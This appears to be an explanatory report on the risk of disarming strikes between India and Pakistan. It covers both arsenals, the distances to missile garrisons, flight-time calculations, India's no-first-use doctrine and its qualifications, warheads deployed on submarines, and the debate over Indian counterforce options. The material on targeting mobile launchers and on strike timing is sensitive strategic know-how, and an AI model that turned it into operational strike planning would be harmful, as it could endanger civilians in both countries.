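# AI-enabled surveillance and the risk of disarming strikes between India and Pakistan

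## The two arsenals, the distances between them and the main terms

India and Pakistan are neighbours with a long-running dispute, mainly over Kashmir. Both have been openly nuclear-armed since their tests in May 1998. They fought four wars between 1947 and 1999. Their air forces clashed in late February 2019, and the two countries fought again from 7 to 10 May 2025, in the conflict that India calls Operation Sindoor.

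A disarming strike is an attack that aims to destroy an opponent's nuclear weapons so thoroughly that the opponent cannot fire any back. Whether India could carry one out against Pakistan has become a more pressing question as India has become better at finding targets. In *India's Counterforce Temptations* (2019), the political scientists Christopher Clary and Vipin Narang pointed out that since 2003 India had been acquiring accurate missiles at higher readiness, more surveillance platforms, and air and missile defences, all beyond what a purely retaliatory force needs. They thought India wanted options against Pakistan's longer-range nuclear weapons, but doubted that such an attack would work. Artificial intelligence is relevant to the search for targets because Pakistan keeps its nuclear missiles on trucks, and human analysts alone cannot look through everything that satellites and drones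 collect over a country of roughly 800,000 square kilometres.

### The main terms

Counterforce means attacking an opponent's nuclear weapons and the systems that control them. An Indian missile aimed at the launcher garages in Pakistan's Gujranwala garrison would be counterforce. Countervalue means attacking or threatening to attack cities and industry. A Pakistani missile aimed at central Mumbai would be an example.

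A disarming strike is a counterforce attack meant to leave the opponent unable to retaliate with nuclear weapons. To disarm Pakistan, India would have to destroy its missile trucks, nuclear-capable aircraft and warhead stores before crews could fit surviving warheads to surviving missiles or aircraft. One missed truck with one warhead could still wreck the middle of an Indian city. Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after an attack. A submarine provides it if the submarine is at sea when bombs fall on its home port and can still fire its missiles.

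A mobile launcher, formally a transporter-erector-launcher (TEL), is a truck that carries a missile, raises it upright and fires it. Pakistan's Shaheen-II missile, for example, rides on a six-axle truck that its crew can drive out of the garrison in a crisis. Clary and Narang class attacks on mobile launchers, bunkers and warhead stores as "hard" counterforce. They class attacks on spread-out targets, such as military bases, as "soft" counterforce, because a single fission warhead would do serious damage there. Most of the difficulty of a disarming strike lies in hard counterforce.

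### Warheads and delivery systems

Pakistan has never disclosed the size of its arsenal, and outside estimates for both countries rest on official statements, news reports and commercial satellite images. Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook, that India had about 190 warheads in January 2026 and Pakistan about 170. In September 2026, the Federation of American Scientists, a research group in Washington, also published an estimate of about 190 for India, with more than 160 of them for launchers already in service, according to The Week's *How big is India's nuclear arsenal* (2026). The other 30 are for new missiles, according to Hindustan Times' *India's nuclear arsenal estimated at 190 warheads, including 30 for new missiles* (2026). Hans Kristensen worked on both estimates, so they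 don't independently confirm each other.

Estimates of warhead numbers start from the amount of bomb material. India had produced 730 kg of weapon-grade plutonium by the beginning of 2026, give or take 170 kg. At about 4 kg a warhead, that is enough for between 140 (560 ÷ 4) and 225 (900 ÷ 4) warheads. India has probably not used all of it and is unlikely to build many more warheads than it has launchers, so the number of launchers narrows the range.

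Fissile material is a much weaker guide to the size of Pakistan's arsenal. In *Pakistan nuclear weapons, 2025*, part of the regular Nuclear Notebook column, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025) calculate that Pakistan's uranium and plutonium could in theory supply 308 to 569 warheads. They estimate that it has 170, mainly because it lacks the launchers for several hundred and probably keeps material in reserve. They also think that Pakistan adds 5 to 10 warheads a year and could reach about 200 by the late 2020s. That growth is hard to reconcile with their total, which has not changed since 2023, and the mismatch suggests that these numbers are uncertain.

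The table gives the main systems in service, with ranges and assigned warheads as Kristensen and Korda estimate them for January 2026.

| Country | System | Type | Range (km) | Warheads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | Jaguar IS, Mirage 2000H | Aircraft | 1,600–1,850 | 48 |
| India | Prithvi-II | Land-based ballistic missile | 250–350 | 24 |
| India | Agni-I | Land-based ballistic missile | over 700 | 16 |
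| India | Agni-II | Land-based ballistic missile | over 2,000 | 16 |
| India | Agni-III, Agni-IV | Land-based ballistic missiles | over 3,200; over 3,500 | 24 |
| India | Agni-V | Land-based ballistic missile | over 5,000 | 24 |
| India | K-15 | Submarine-launched ballistic missile | 700 | 12 |
| Pakistan | Mirage III/V | Aircraft | 2,100 | 36 |
| Pakistan | Nasr | Land-based ballistic missile | 70 | 24 |
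| Pakistan | Abdali | Land-based ballistic missile | 200 | 10 |
| Pakistan | Ghaznavi | Land-based ballistic missile | 300 | 16 |
| Pakistan | Shaheen-I/IA | Land-based ballistic missile | 750/900 | 16 |
| Pakistan | Babur-1/1A | Land-based cruise missile | 350/450 | 12 |
| Pakistan | Ghauri | Land-based ballistic missile | 1,250 | 24 |
| Pakistan | Shaheen-II | Land-based ballistic missile | 2,000 | 24 |

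Another 26 Indian and 8 Pakistani warheads are probably meant for new missiles. The count for India is up from 172 two years earlier in Kristensen and colleagues' *Indian nuclear weapons, 2024*.

Sources disagree on some of the ranges. Pakistan declared a range of 450 km for the Abdali after a test on 3 May 2025, more than double SIPRI's figure. The Pakistani government has reported a range of 1,500 km for the Shaheen-II, while US Air Force intelligence has reported 2,000 km.

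Pakistan's 126 land-based launchers matter most for the question of a disarming strike. Fifty of them carry the Nasr, the Abdali or the Ghaznavi, which have a range of at most 300 km, according to SIPRI. The other 76 carry the missiles that threaten targets deeper in India, and an Indian planner would have to find those first. Kristensen and colleagues think that all of Pakistan's launchers are dual-capable, meaning that they can carry either a conventional or a nuclear weapon, so a launcher truck seen from above may have no nuclear role.

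India is also developing the Agni-P, a land-based missile with a range of 1,000 to 2,000 km, and the K-4, a submarine-launched missile with a range of 3,500 km. Its Agni-V can already carry several warheads aimed at separate targets, a capability known as MIRV. Pakistan is developing its own MIRV missile, the Ababeel, and the Shaheen-III, which has a range of 2,750 km.

India is well ahead at sea. SIPRI thinks India may already have put about 12 warheads on a submarine for occasional patrols. The Arms Control Association's *India Commissions Third Ballistic Missile Submarine* (2026) cites Indian press reports that the navy commissioned a third ballistic missile submarine, INS Aridhaman, on 3 April 2026, though the government has not officially announced it. Pakistan has announced two tests of its submarine-launched cruise missile, the Babur-3, the last in 2018, but the missile is not yet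 in service.

The table does not include BrahMos, a supersonic cruise missile that India developed with Russia. The missile carries a conventional warhead, but it is central to discussions of a disarming strike.

### Geography

Pakistan is long and thin, and its long side faces India. The straight-line distance from the Line of Control, the military line that divides Kashmir, to the Khyber Pass on the Afghan frontier is only about 260 km. Lahore, the country's second-largest city and home to an army corps headquarters, is about 25 km from the border. Army headquarters is at Rawalpindi, beside the capital Islamabad, roughly 100 km from the Line of Control.

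The missile bases are not much deeper inside Pakistan. Satellite images suggest that at least six garrisons may have a nuclear role, though Kristensen and colleagues consider that count very uncertain. Gujranwala is about 60 km from India, Pano Aqil 85 km and Akro 145 km. Khuzdar, in the western province of Balochistan, is the known site farthest from India. It is about 250 km west of Pano Aqil, based on the coordinates in the Notebook, so it is at most about 335 km from the Indian border. Every known Pakistani missile base is within range of the Agni-I, which can fly more than 700 km.

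India has more room than Pakistan, and much of its territory is within reach of only Pakistan's medium-range missiles and aircraft. The Ghaznavi cannot hit Delhi from anywhere in Pakistan. Pakistan designed the Shaheen-III with these distances in mind. Khalid Kidwai, a retired general, advises the National Command Authority, which is in charge of Pakistan's nuclear weapons. He has explained that Pakistan chose the missile's 2,750 km range to reach the Andaman and Nicobar Islands, far out in the Indian Ocean, in case India based weapons there.

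### How long a missile takes

A BrahMos that flies 300 km can reach nearly all of the known garrisons from a launch point close to the border. Its makers advertise a speed of 2.8 times that of sound. Sound travels at about 340 metres a second at sea level and about 295 in the cold air above 11 km, so at that speed the missile covers between 0.83 and 0.95 km each second.

- Low flight: 300 km ÷ 0.95 km/s ≈ 315 seconds, or five and a quarter minutes.
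- High flight: 300 km ÷ 0.83 km/s ≈ 360 seconds, or six minutes.

A subsonic cruise missile such as Pakistan's Babur would need at least a quarter of an hour for the same distance.

A ballistic missile's motor burns for a short time and the missile then coasts along an arc, so the distance fixes the speed it needs. Over 600 km, a little more than the distance from the garrison at Sargodha to Delhi, the curve of the Earth hardly matters, and the missile needs the least speed if it leaves at 45 degrees. The range R then equals v²/g, where v is the speed when the motor stops and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s².

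- Speed: v = √(9.81 × 600,000) ≈ 2,430 m/s, about seven times the speed of sound.
- Speed over the ground: 2,430 × cos 45° ≈ 1,720 m/s.
- Time: 600,000 ÷ 1,720 ≈ 350 seconds.

Because the missile starts from rest, a one-minute motor burn adds about half a minute, bringing the total flight time to a little over six minutes. On a flatter path, at 30 degrees, the missile needs about 7 per cent more speed (2,610 m/s) but coasts for only about 266 seconds, making the total just under 300 seconds with the same allowance for the burn.

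That agrees well with the published work. The physicists Mian, Rajaraman and Ramana (2003), in *Early Warning in South Asia*, modelled flights between likely launch sites and targets, with equations and numerically, and found times as short as 300 seconds. *Missile-Induced Systemic Compression And Crisis Stability In South Asia* gives five to ten minutes for the Ababeel. A blog of the Center for International Strategic Studies (CISS), an Islamabad think tank, puts the two countries less than three minutes apart. On the formula above, a missile on a 45-degree arc covers only about 160 km in three minutes, even with no time added for the engine burn. The claim fits a launcher near the border and a target just across it, such as Lahore, but a flight from Sargodha to Delhi would take about twice as long.

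Scientific American reported that an early-warning radar of the kind India has imported from Israel could detect a missile and work out its course within 110 seconds of launch. If the missile's flight lasted five minutes, that would leave about 190 seconds to judge the warning, reach a leader and act. American specialists once took eight minutes to establish that a warning of a Soviet launch was false.

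### Why Pakistan threatens to go first

India has the stronger conventional forces, and Pakistan has little ground to give up while it waits for help or mobilises. Pakistan therefore refuses to promise that it will use nuclear weapons only in retaliation. Kidwai said in May 2024 that "Pakistan does not have a No First Use policy."

This led to full-spectrum deterrence, the policy of holding nuclear options at battlefield, regional and strategic range. In a 2023 speech, Kidwai said the weapons' ranges run from zero metres to 2,750 km, with a matching spread of explosive yields, and that Pakistan can choose freely among cities, Indian nuclear forces and troops on the battlefield as targets.

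Pakistan developed the bottom end of that spectrum in response to a change in Indian war plans. In December 2001 militants attacked India's parliament, and India ordered its army to mobilise in full. The mobilisation was slow, which gave Pakistan time to prepare and other governments time to press for restraint, and India never attacked. The Indian Army concluded that it needed limited offensives that it could launch within days, a plan that became known as Cold Start. Pakistani planners, by Kidwai's account, expected eight or nine brigades, some 32,000 to 36,000 troops, to cross the border at several points within two to four days. Pakistan responded with the Nasr, a small nuclear-capable missile that it first tested in 2011 and that US intelligence has listed as deployed since 2013. The Nasr flies 60 to 70 km, about the distance from the Gujranwala garrison to the border, so it is of little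 use except against an army inside Pakistan.

India sees Pakistan's nuclear arsenal as protection for the people who attack India. Clary and Narang cite a count of more than 30,000 Indian civilians and security personnel killed by militants in three decades, and New Delhi blames Pakistani sponsorship for most of the violence. By the early 1990s, Indian intelligence analysts had concluded that Pakistan would use its nuclear cover to keep up the violence in Kashmir. When gunmen killed 166 people in Mumbai in 2008, India had its Cold Start plans, but Prime Minister Manmohan Singh held back because any attack heavy enough to deter Pakistan's army seemed to risk a nuclear reply. A government in that position has an obvious reason to consider whether it could remove the nuclear threat altogether.

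Pakistanis now disagree about how much full-spectrum deterrence achieves. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *How the bomb failed to deliver security in Pakistan* (2026) describes the policy as a promise to prevent aggression at every level of conflict, and calls that promise huge but false because it did not prevent the fighting of May 2025. In *Denying Space for War in South Asia*, Kazmi (2026), a Pakistani brigadier, takes the same fighting as proof that the policy is indispensable, because nuclear weapons set a ceiling on the conflict and conventional forces restored the balance beneath it. General Kidwai claimed more in 2015, saying that battlefield nuclear weapons had blocked the way to serious Indian military operations of any kind. However, Kidwai had ground offensives in mind, and India used missiles and aircraft in 2025. In *Stability under Pressure*, Akhtar (2026), also writing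 from Pakistan, wants the country to respond with "doctrinal discipline" rather than louder nuclear signals.

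## India's no-first-use pledge and the readiness of its weapons

India has promised never to be the first to use nuclear weapons. If it keeps that promise, it cannot open a war with a nuclear disarming strike, however well it can find Pakistan's launchers. The promise covers only nuclear weapons, so India could attack the same launchers with conventional BrahMos missiles without breaking it.

### From the 1999 draft to the 2003 doctrine

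In August 1999 India's national security adviser, Brajesh Mishra, released a draft doctrine by the National Security Advisory Board, a panel of experts. In the full text, published by the Arms Control Association as *India's Draft Nuclear Doctrine*, the board promised that India "will not be the first to initiate a nuclear strike". It also wanted forces that could survive an attack and go from peacetime deployment to full readiness in the shortest possible time. The government called the draft illustrative.

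The official doctrine followed a boast by Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf. In December 2002, after India had stood its army down, Musharraf claimed to have warned Indian leaders not to expect a conventional war if they attacked. According to Clary and Narang, this convinced India that it needed a public doctrine that stressed the certainty of massive retaliation. The Prime Minister's Office (2003) released a summary on 4 January, with these main points:

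- India will use nuclear weapons only "in retaliation against a nuclear attack on Indian territory or on Indian forces anywhere".
- Retaliation to a first strike will be "massive and designed to inflict unacceptable damage".
- India will not use nuclear weapons against states that have none.
- If anyone attacks India or its forces on a large scale with biological or chemical weapons, India keeps the option of a nuclear reply.
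- Only the Political Council of the Nuclear Command Authority, which the prime minister chairs, can authorise nuclear use.

The phrase "Indian forces anywhere" covers Indian troops inside Pakistan. If Pakistan fired a single nuclear-armed Nasr missile at an Indian armoured column on Pakistani soil, India's stated policy would be massive retaliation. In 2003 India also added an exception for biological and chemical attacks, which allows it to use nuclear weapons first in response to them.

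The summary does not specify any targets. Massive retaliation could mean destroying Pakistani cities or whatever nuclear forces Pakistan had left. Ministers reviewed the targeting strategy at the same meeting but published none of it, and India has never released the full doctrine.

The pledge had opponents from the beginning. In January 2003 the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that India's advisory board had urged the government to review the pledge. The defence minister, George Fernandes, refused, arguing that India could already strike back adequately after a nuclear attack.

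### Who has qualified the pledge

Atal Bihari Vajpayee was prime minister when India adopted the pledge. In February 2000 he had cast doubt on it by saying that Pakistan was mistaken if it thought India would "wait for them to drop a bomb and face destruction". Clary and Narang found no attempt to reconcile that remark with the doctrine his government published in 2003.

In October 2010 Shivshankar Menon, then national security adviser, told India's National Defence College that the policy was no first use "against non-nuclear weapons states". Read literally, the pledge would not cover Pakistan, which has nuclear weapons. Some analysts, including Narang, thought at the time that the wording was a mistake, but the Delhi analyst Dhruva Jaishankar insisted that it was deliberate. The foreign ministry did not correct the speech on its website. In May 2012, however, a junior foreign minister told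 the lower house of parliament that India's doctrine included a posture of no first use, without limiting it to non-nuclear states (Lok Sabha, *Nuclear Doctrine*, 2012).

Also in 2012, a private task force of retired officials proposed a looser definition. P.R. Chari, a former senior defence official, chaired it, and its members included a former commander of India's nuclear forces. Under their proposal, India would promise only not to "initiate" nuclear use, and an enemy would count as having initiated it once it was fitting and deploying warheads with intent to use them. The government did not adopt the proposal. *India's Nuclear Doctrine* (Chari, 2014) recounts that Prime Minister Manmohan Singh instead suggested a global convention against first use in April 2014.

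Lieutenant General B.S. Nagal had also commanded the nuclear forces, and then advised the prime minister's office on nuclear matters. In June 2014, after retiring, he called on India to replace no first use with "ambiguity", which would allow it to strike pre-emptively or as soon as it detected a Pakistani launch. He also questioned whether the pledge was moral in a democracy, since it would require leaders to accept heavy casualties even if they knew that Pakistan was preparing to fire. Clary and Narang cite a 2015 article by Nagal to support the claims that limited nuclear exchanges would put India's command system under great strain and that a disarming strike would make the threat of massive retaliation more believable. The articles caused a stir among Indian strategists, but official policy stayed the same.

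Menon returned to the subject in a 2016 memoir, *Choices*, two years after leaving office. This is the most important of these statements because Menon had been responsible for the arsenal. Menon concluded that no first use served India's interests, but described a "gray area": "Circumstances are conceivable in which India might find it useful to strike first". The example was a nuclear-armed enemy that had declared it would certainly use its weapons, when India was certain that a launch was imminent. Menon thought the public doctrine did not address that case. In March 2017 Menon added that the doctrine "has far greater flexibility than it gets credit for".

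Manohar Parrikar, then India's defence minister, questioned the no-first-use pledge at a book launch in November 2016, asking "why should I bind myself?" He preferred to say only that India was a responsible nuclear power. Parrikar said he was speaking in a personal capacity, and the government issued no formal rebuke.

Defence minister Rajnath Singh spoke on 16 August 2019 at Pokhran, the site of India's nuclear tests. He posted on Twitter that India had "strictly adhered" to no first use, but that "What happens in future depends on the circumstances", as The Hindu (2019) reported. He also said much the same to a news agency, according to Firstpost's *India's 'no first use' nuclear policy depends on 'circumstances' in future* (2019), so the remark is unlikely to have been a slip. Dalton (2019) wrote in *Much Ado About India's No-first-use Nuke Policy* that Singh "appeared to nullify" the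 pledge. That is stronger than what Singh said, since he confirmed the policy up to that day and declined to guarantee it afterwards. The government did not retract his words, but in March 2020 V. Muraleedharan, a junior foreign minister, told parliament that "There has been no change in India's nuclear doctrine", as Udayavani's *No change in India's nuclear doctrine* (2020) reported.

In an address on 12 May 2025, two days after the fighting with Pakistan ended, Prime Minister Narendra Modi said that India would not tolerate "nuclear blackmail" and would strike militants who sheltered behind it. This was official policy, but it concerned conventional attacks under the threat of Pakistani nuclear use and did not change the conditions for using India's own nuclear weapons. When India's defence minister then criticised Pakistan over its arsenal, Pakistan's Foreign Office replied that Pakistan's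 conventional forces were enough to deter India, without the "self-imposed 'nuclear blackmail' that New Delhi suffers", Dawn reported.

India repeated both positions at the United Nations in October 2026. On 9 October it warned Pakistan that nuclear threats would not stop it from responding to terrorist attacks, according to IANS's *We will not bow to nuclear blackmail* (2026). On 19 October its representative, the Congress party politician Manish Tewari, repeated an offer to write no first use into a multilateral legal agreement, according to IANS's *India offers to put no-first-use of nuclear weapons commitment* (2026). Tewari also said that humans must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, The Indian Awaaz's *India Reiterates Offer to Make Its Nuclear No-First-Use Commitment* (2026) reported. India gives up little by making this offer while Pakistan refuses to make any such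 promise, but the offer clearly restates the policy of the government of the day.

### Does striking just before a Pakistani launch count as first use?

In a Pakistani nuclear attack, crews would fit warheads to missiles, leaders would order a launch, the missiles would fly for about five minutes, and the warheads would explode. The 2003 doctrine plainly allows India to use nuclear weapons after the explosion. It is less clear whether India could fire while the missiles were in the air, when an attack had begun but no weapon had gone off. Menon's gray area comes earlier, after Pakistan has decided to launch but before it has done so.

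On an ordinary reading of the 2003 text, a strike by India after Pakistan had armed its missiles but before it launched them would be first use, because India cannot retaliate against an attack that has not happened. The 1999 draft, which used the word "initiate", left more room for such a strike. If arming missiles counts as initiating a strike, Pakistan would in a sense have gone first, even if India's weapons exploded first. The 2012 task force took this view. But the government dropped "initiate" from its 2003 summary, and in 2026 it was still promising not to be the first to "use" nuclear weapons. The wording therefore favours the strict reading, although no Indian government has said outright that pre-emption is forbidden.

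Deciding what counts as evidence of an imminent launch is harder than interpreting the pledge's wording. Surveillance images cannot show whether Pakistan has decided to launch. At best, India might intercept an order, or see missile trucks leaving their garrisons and guarded convoys leaving warhead stores. Pakistan would probably move its trucks in any serious crisis, if only to protect them, and they can carry conventional missiles too. If India required certainty that a launch was coming, it might never be entitled to pre-empt, but with a lower standard it could persuade itself to launch a nuclear strike in almost any grave crisis. Clary and Narang ask whether verbal threats and Nasr batteries moving towards the front would be enough, and no serving official has answered publicly.

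India could also carry out a nuclear disarming strike without relying on this ambiguity, and remain within its doctrine, if Pakistan used nuclear weapons first. Menon wrote that if Pakistan used a battlefield nuclear weapon, even against Indian troops in Pakistan, India would be free to undertake "a comprehensive first strike". Menon seems to use "first strike" to mean a disarming strike, whereas "first use" means firing the first nuclear weapon of a war.

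The official record supports the view that the pledge still holds. Ministers restated it in 2003, 2012 and 2020, and India's representative did so in 2026. Most of those who questioned it after 2003 were out of office, while Parrikar spoke in a personal capacity and Rajnath Singh spoke about the future. The pledge also suits India's interests. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that India, as the larger and richer country, has good reason to keep any war with Pakistan non-nuclear. India could also absorb a Pakistani nuclear attack and still do unacceptable damage in return.

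Those who think the pledge is hollow reply that India would gain nothing by withdrawing it. A formal withdrawal would harm India diplomatically, whereas officials could reinterpret the doctrine in private without such harm. On this view, Menon's book is better evidence of India's policy than repeated answers in parliament, because it shows how someone who had managed the arsenal understood the rules. Clary and Narang cite these statements in a wider argument that India is seeking options for a disarming strike.

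India's declared policy has not changed since 2003, and there is no public evidence of an order or plan for pre-emption. But senior people have described an exception, the government has not ruled it out, and outsiders cannot check what the full doctrine permits. A Pakistani planner who had to guarantee that the country's weapons would survive could therefore not rely on the pledge.

### From separated warheads to sealed canisters

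A no-first-use pledge is easier to believe when the country making it cannot launch quickly. After the 1998 tests, India was thought to store its warheads apart from its missiles and aircraft, an arrangement the scholar Ashley Tellis called a "recessed deterrent". Crews had to put the parts together before any launch, which took time and gave an opponent some chance of noticing.

A canisterised missile travels in a sealed, climate-controlled tube that doubles as its launcher, probably with the warhead already fitted. According to South Asian Voices (2026), an online journal, this cuts launch preparation from hours to minutes. India's defence research agency has advertised its canisterised Agni-V as launchable "from anywhere at anytime". *Is India Putting Nuclear Warheads to Sea?* (India's World, 2026) describes the agency's video of a January 2015 test, in which the canister's seal stayed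 intact until launch. Narang concluded from such evidence in 2018 that the old picture of a disassembled force might no longer be accurate.

The video shows that India can store and fire a complete missile from a sealed tube, but not that the tubes in Indian garrisons hold live warheads in peacetime. Kristensen and Korda do not count any of India's land-based warheads as deployed. The long-range Agni-V is mainly a weapon against China. The Agni-P, another canisterised missile, would matter more to Pakistan because of its shorter range, but India has not yet put it into service.

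### Twelve warheads on one submarine

Separating warheads from missiles makes little sense on a submarine, because it would be impractical for the crew to surface during a war to collect and install the warheads. Kunal Singh (2026) explains in *Practice Makes Deterrence* that fitting them in port during a crisis would also be difficult, since it could look like preparation for an attack and an enemy might bomb the submarine before it sailed.

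Kristensen and Korda think India may have put about 12 warheads on a single submarine, whereas all earlier SIPRI yearbooks had counted India's whole arsenal as stored. They attach "considerable uncertainty" to the new figure, which they inferred from India's use of canisters and its submarine patrols. Satellites can photograph a submarine at its pier but not the inside of its closed missile tubes, and India's defence ministry has confirmed nothing.

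The number probably comes from the capacity of INS Arihant, India's first ballistic missile submarine. Its four tubes can carry up to 12 short-range K-15 missiles, so 12 warheads would be one full load. There is also a little evidence from India. Modi announced Arihant's first deterrence patrol in November 2018, and an unnamed former admiral told The Wire, an Indian news site, that the submarine had carried nuclear-armed missiles.

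Submarines carrying warheads are well suited to a policy of retaliation, because if India is confident that one boat will survive any attack, it has less reason to strike early for fear of losing its weapons. With three submarines in service, India can in principle keep one at sea at all times. CISS (2026) expects continuous patrols to raise the number of deployed warheads.

Missile range limits what India's present submarine force could do to Pakistan. Kunal Singh thinks India will most likely keep its submarines in the Bay of Bengal, off its east coast. Those waters are about 1,400 km from Pakistan at their closest, and the K-15 missile has a range of only 700 or 750 km. Arihant would have to sail round to the Arabian Sea to threaten Karachi. The longer-range K-4 would remove that problem, but it probably needs more tests before it is fully operational.

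The same deployment removes a warning sign. While India kept its warheads in storage, Pakistan could hope to notice them moving and take some reassurance if they did not. Submarines and truck-mounted missile canisters that already carry warheads look the same in routine operations as they do just before a war. Pakistan's intelligence services would have less evidence of India's intentions and might assume the worst.

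Patrols also loosen political control. A submerged crew may be out of contact when India needs it to fire, so India must either accept that the submarine might be unable to fire or give its officers some ability to do so without a fresh order. Britain's submarines reportedly carry letters from the prime minister for such a case. Kunal Singh believes India can do without such letters, because it has so much territory to hide land-based missiles in and has promised not to fire first. India would still need reliable communications, and its civilian leaders would need to trust its officers more than they have so far.

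### Pakistan's response

In the *Transcript of the Press Briefing by the Spokesperson* (2026), dated 11 June, the spokesperson for Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs declined to endorse the method behind SIPRI's figure but said that Pakistan was "not surprised". The spokesperson added that India's arsenal might be larger than outsiders estimate and that canisters and submarines "complicate crisis stability". The latter point fairly describes the loss of warning, though Pakistan also has an interest in portraying India as the country changing the rules.

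Zamir Akram, a former Pakistani ambassador, goes much further in *Deterrence dynamics in South Asia* (2026), calling no first use "spurious". He considers it obvious that the deployed warheads are aimed at Pakistan, arguing that India is too weak to risk a confrontation with China. This argument is weak, because a country facing a stronger nuclear rival has more reason to want weapons that can survive an attack. Kristensen and Korda judge that India's recent investment in longer-range weapons is focused on China. Akram also suggests that the 12 warheads may be spread across all three submarines, whereas SIPRI estimates that they are on one.

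Akram wants Pakistan to consider deploying nuclear weapons of its own. South Asian Voices warns of pressure on Pakistan to hand weapons to military units in peacetime and raise their alert level. Kristensen and Korda report that Pakistan still kept its warheads in separate storage as of January 2026. Pakistan's foreign ministry spokesperson promised unspecified measures to preserve strategic stability and said the country would not try to match India warhead for warhead.

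## The argument that India is building a first-strike option, and its critics

Clary and Narang argued in 2019 that India was developing the means to destroy Pakistan's long-range nuclear weapons, possibly before Pakistan had fired any of them. They inferred this from India's military problem, statements by senior Indians and India's purchases. No public Indian document sets out such a plan, so their case depends on whether another explanation fits the evidence equally well.

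### From one battlefield weapon to a disarming strike

The argument starts from India's threat of massive retaliation if Pakistan fires a Nasr at Indian tanks inside Pakistan. Most outsiders take that to mean destroying Pakistani cities. Many analysts doubt that an Indian leader would kill millions of civilians because Pakistan had killed Indian soldiers on its own soil. If Pakistan's generals doubt it too, the threat will not stop them from using the Nasr.

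India could instead reply in proportion, for instance with one warhead on a Pakistani military base. Some Indian strategists have recommended this because the threat is easier to believe. But it would not make India's people any safer, because Pakistan would still have its long-range missiles and could either stop or destroy one or several Indian cities.

Destroying Pakistan's long-range weapons in one attack seems to avoid both problems. Clary and Narang thought Pakistan had perhaps several dozen of them on land. An attack on all of them would be massive, as India's doctrine requires, but would not be aimed at cities. India could leave the short-range Nasr batteries for later. If the attack worked, India could then fight whatever conventional war it chose, and the prospect of such a war might deter Pakistan from backing militants.

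Pakistan can follow the same reasoning. If it expected to lose its long-range weapons as soon as it fired one Nasr, it would have a motive to fire everything at the outset, and India would then have a motive to strike before Pakistan fired anything. Clary and Narang thought this explained why Menon, Nagal and others kept looking for an exception to no first use. If India planned only to destroy cities, it could absorb a first strike because enough of its weapons would survive, but if it planned to disarm Pakistan, it would have to strike before Pakistan launched the weapons India meant to destroy.

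### What retaliation alone does not need

The other half of the case rests on India's purchases. In 2003 India had no ballistic missile in service with a range above 250 km, no cruise missile for land targets and no long-endurance drones. By 2018 it had all three, and its satellites could pick out objects about a tenth as large as before.

Accuracy matters to the argument because a retaliatory force needs little of it. A nuclear warhead aimed at the middle of a city can miss by several hundred metres and still destroy the city, but a miss that large would not destroy a bunker. India's Defence Research and Development Organisation (DRDO) had advertised its missiles' precision for years and had funded guidance systems that steer a warhead by comparing the ground below with stored radar or optical images.

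Missile defence also fits a first-strike option, because India's interceptors might stop a few missiles that had survived an Indian attack, though Pakistan's whole arsenal would overwhelm them. Clary and Narang imagined a strike that destroyed 90 per cent of Pakistan's strategic weapons and left about five missiles, but they thought India's defences were nowhere near able to stop even those. The same success rate would leave seven or eight of Pakistan's present 76 longer-range launchers.

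Former officers of India's nuclear command also told Narang that crews could ready and release part of the force within minutes. None of this proves intent. Clary and Narang conceded that nearly all the surveillance equipment has other uses, and their case rests on how well the evidence as a whole fits a first-strike option.

### Their verdict on the option

Clary and Narang judged that India "almost certainly" could not carry out a disarming strike in 2019, and they were unsure that it ever could. Pakistan could add launchers and decoys and move its weapons around faster than India could improve its chances of finding them.

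They also thought that merely pursuing the option was dangerous, because it would encourage Pakistan to scatter its weapons and prepare to fire them early, in a country where militants have attacked military sites. Some countermeasures could make a strike more tempting. India's missile defences gave Pakistan a reason to develop the Ababeel, which carries several warheads, but a single Indian warhead could destroy all of them if it hit the missile on the ground.

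Three months after their article appeared online, and after the air strikes of February 2019, the pair restated their case in a Belfer Center policy brief, *India's New Nuclear Thinking*. They also worried that Indian leaders might wrongly believe a disarming strike would succeed, and so attempt one in an extreme crisis.

They expected an arms race in which Pakistan "sprinted" to keep its weapons safe, but warhead estimates so far do not suggest a sprint. They cited estimates that Pakistan might have as many as 250 warheads by 2025. The estimate for January 2026 is about 170, up from 140–150 in 2018. India's estimated total rose faster over the same period, from 130–140 to about 190. These outside estimates are uncertain, and Pakistan can protect its weapons in ways that a warhead count does not show.

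### India's strike missiles in 2026

Since 2019, India's largest additions have been to its conventional missiles. *India's Rocket Force* (Fogat 2026), a paper for the Indian Army's think tank, gives the ranges of the three main types, which are listed in the first rows of the table. The last column compares those ranges with how far Pakistan's known missile garrisons are from the border.

| Missile | Range (km) | Warhead | Status | What it could reach from the border |
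|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinaka rocket | 45–120 | Conventional | In service; longer versions planned | Gujranwala and Pano Aqil, at full range |
| Pralay ballistic missile | 400–500 | Conventional | First tested in December 2021 | All known garrisons |
| BrahMos cruise missile | 300–800, depending on version | Conventional | In service | Nearly all at 300 km; all at 800 km |
| Agni-P ballistic missile | 1,000–2,000 | Nuclear-capable | In development | All of Pakistan |
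| Agni-V ballistic missile | Over 5,000 | Nuclear, one or several | In service | All of Pakistan, on an altered flight path |

Clary and Narang singled out the 800 km BrahMos, which India did not yet have, as "uniquely tailored for a counterforce role" because of its speed and accuracy. With that range, India could hit Khuzdar, the garrison farthest from the Indian border, from about 465 km inside its own territory. India first used BrahMos in combat in May 2025 (Tarapore 2026, *Tactical Successes and Strategic Challenges in Indian Defense Policy*).

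The Agni-V attracts more attention because it can carry multiple warheads. Kajal and Udoshi (2024) reported for the defence publisher Janes that India first tested it in that configuration on 11 March 2024. On 8 May 2026 India flew what its defence ministry called an "Advanced Agni" with multiple payloads, according to News On AIR's *India conducts successful flight trial of advanced variant of Agni missile* (2026). *India Tests Agni-5 with MIRV Capability*, published by the Delhi defence institute MP-IDSA, identifies that missile as the Agni-V.

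V.K. Saraswat, a former head of DRDO, said the appeal of putting several warheads on one missile was that he might need only one missile where he had needed four. This reduces the number of missiles needed, but not the number of warheads. India already has many shorter-range missiles that can reach Pakistan, so the Agni-V adds less to a disarming strike there than the Cold War associations of multiple-warhead missiles suggest. The Agni-P would suit the task better, but it is still in development. *India's Vertical Proliferation and ICBM Trajectory* (Masood, Baig and Ali, 2026), a paper from the Islamabad think tank CISS, nevertheless describes it as already threatening bunkers and command posts.

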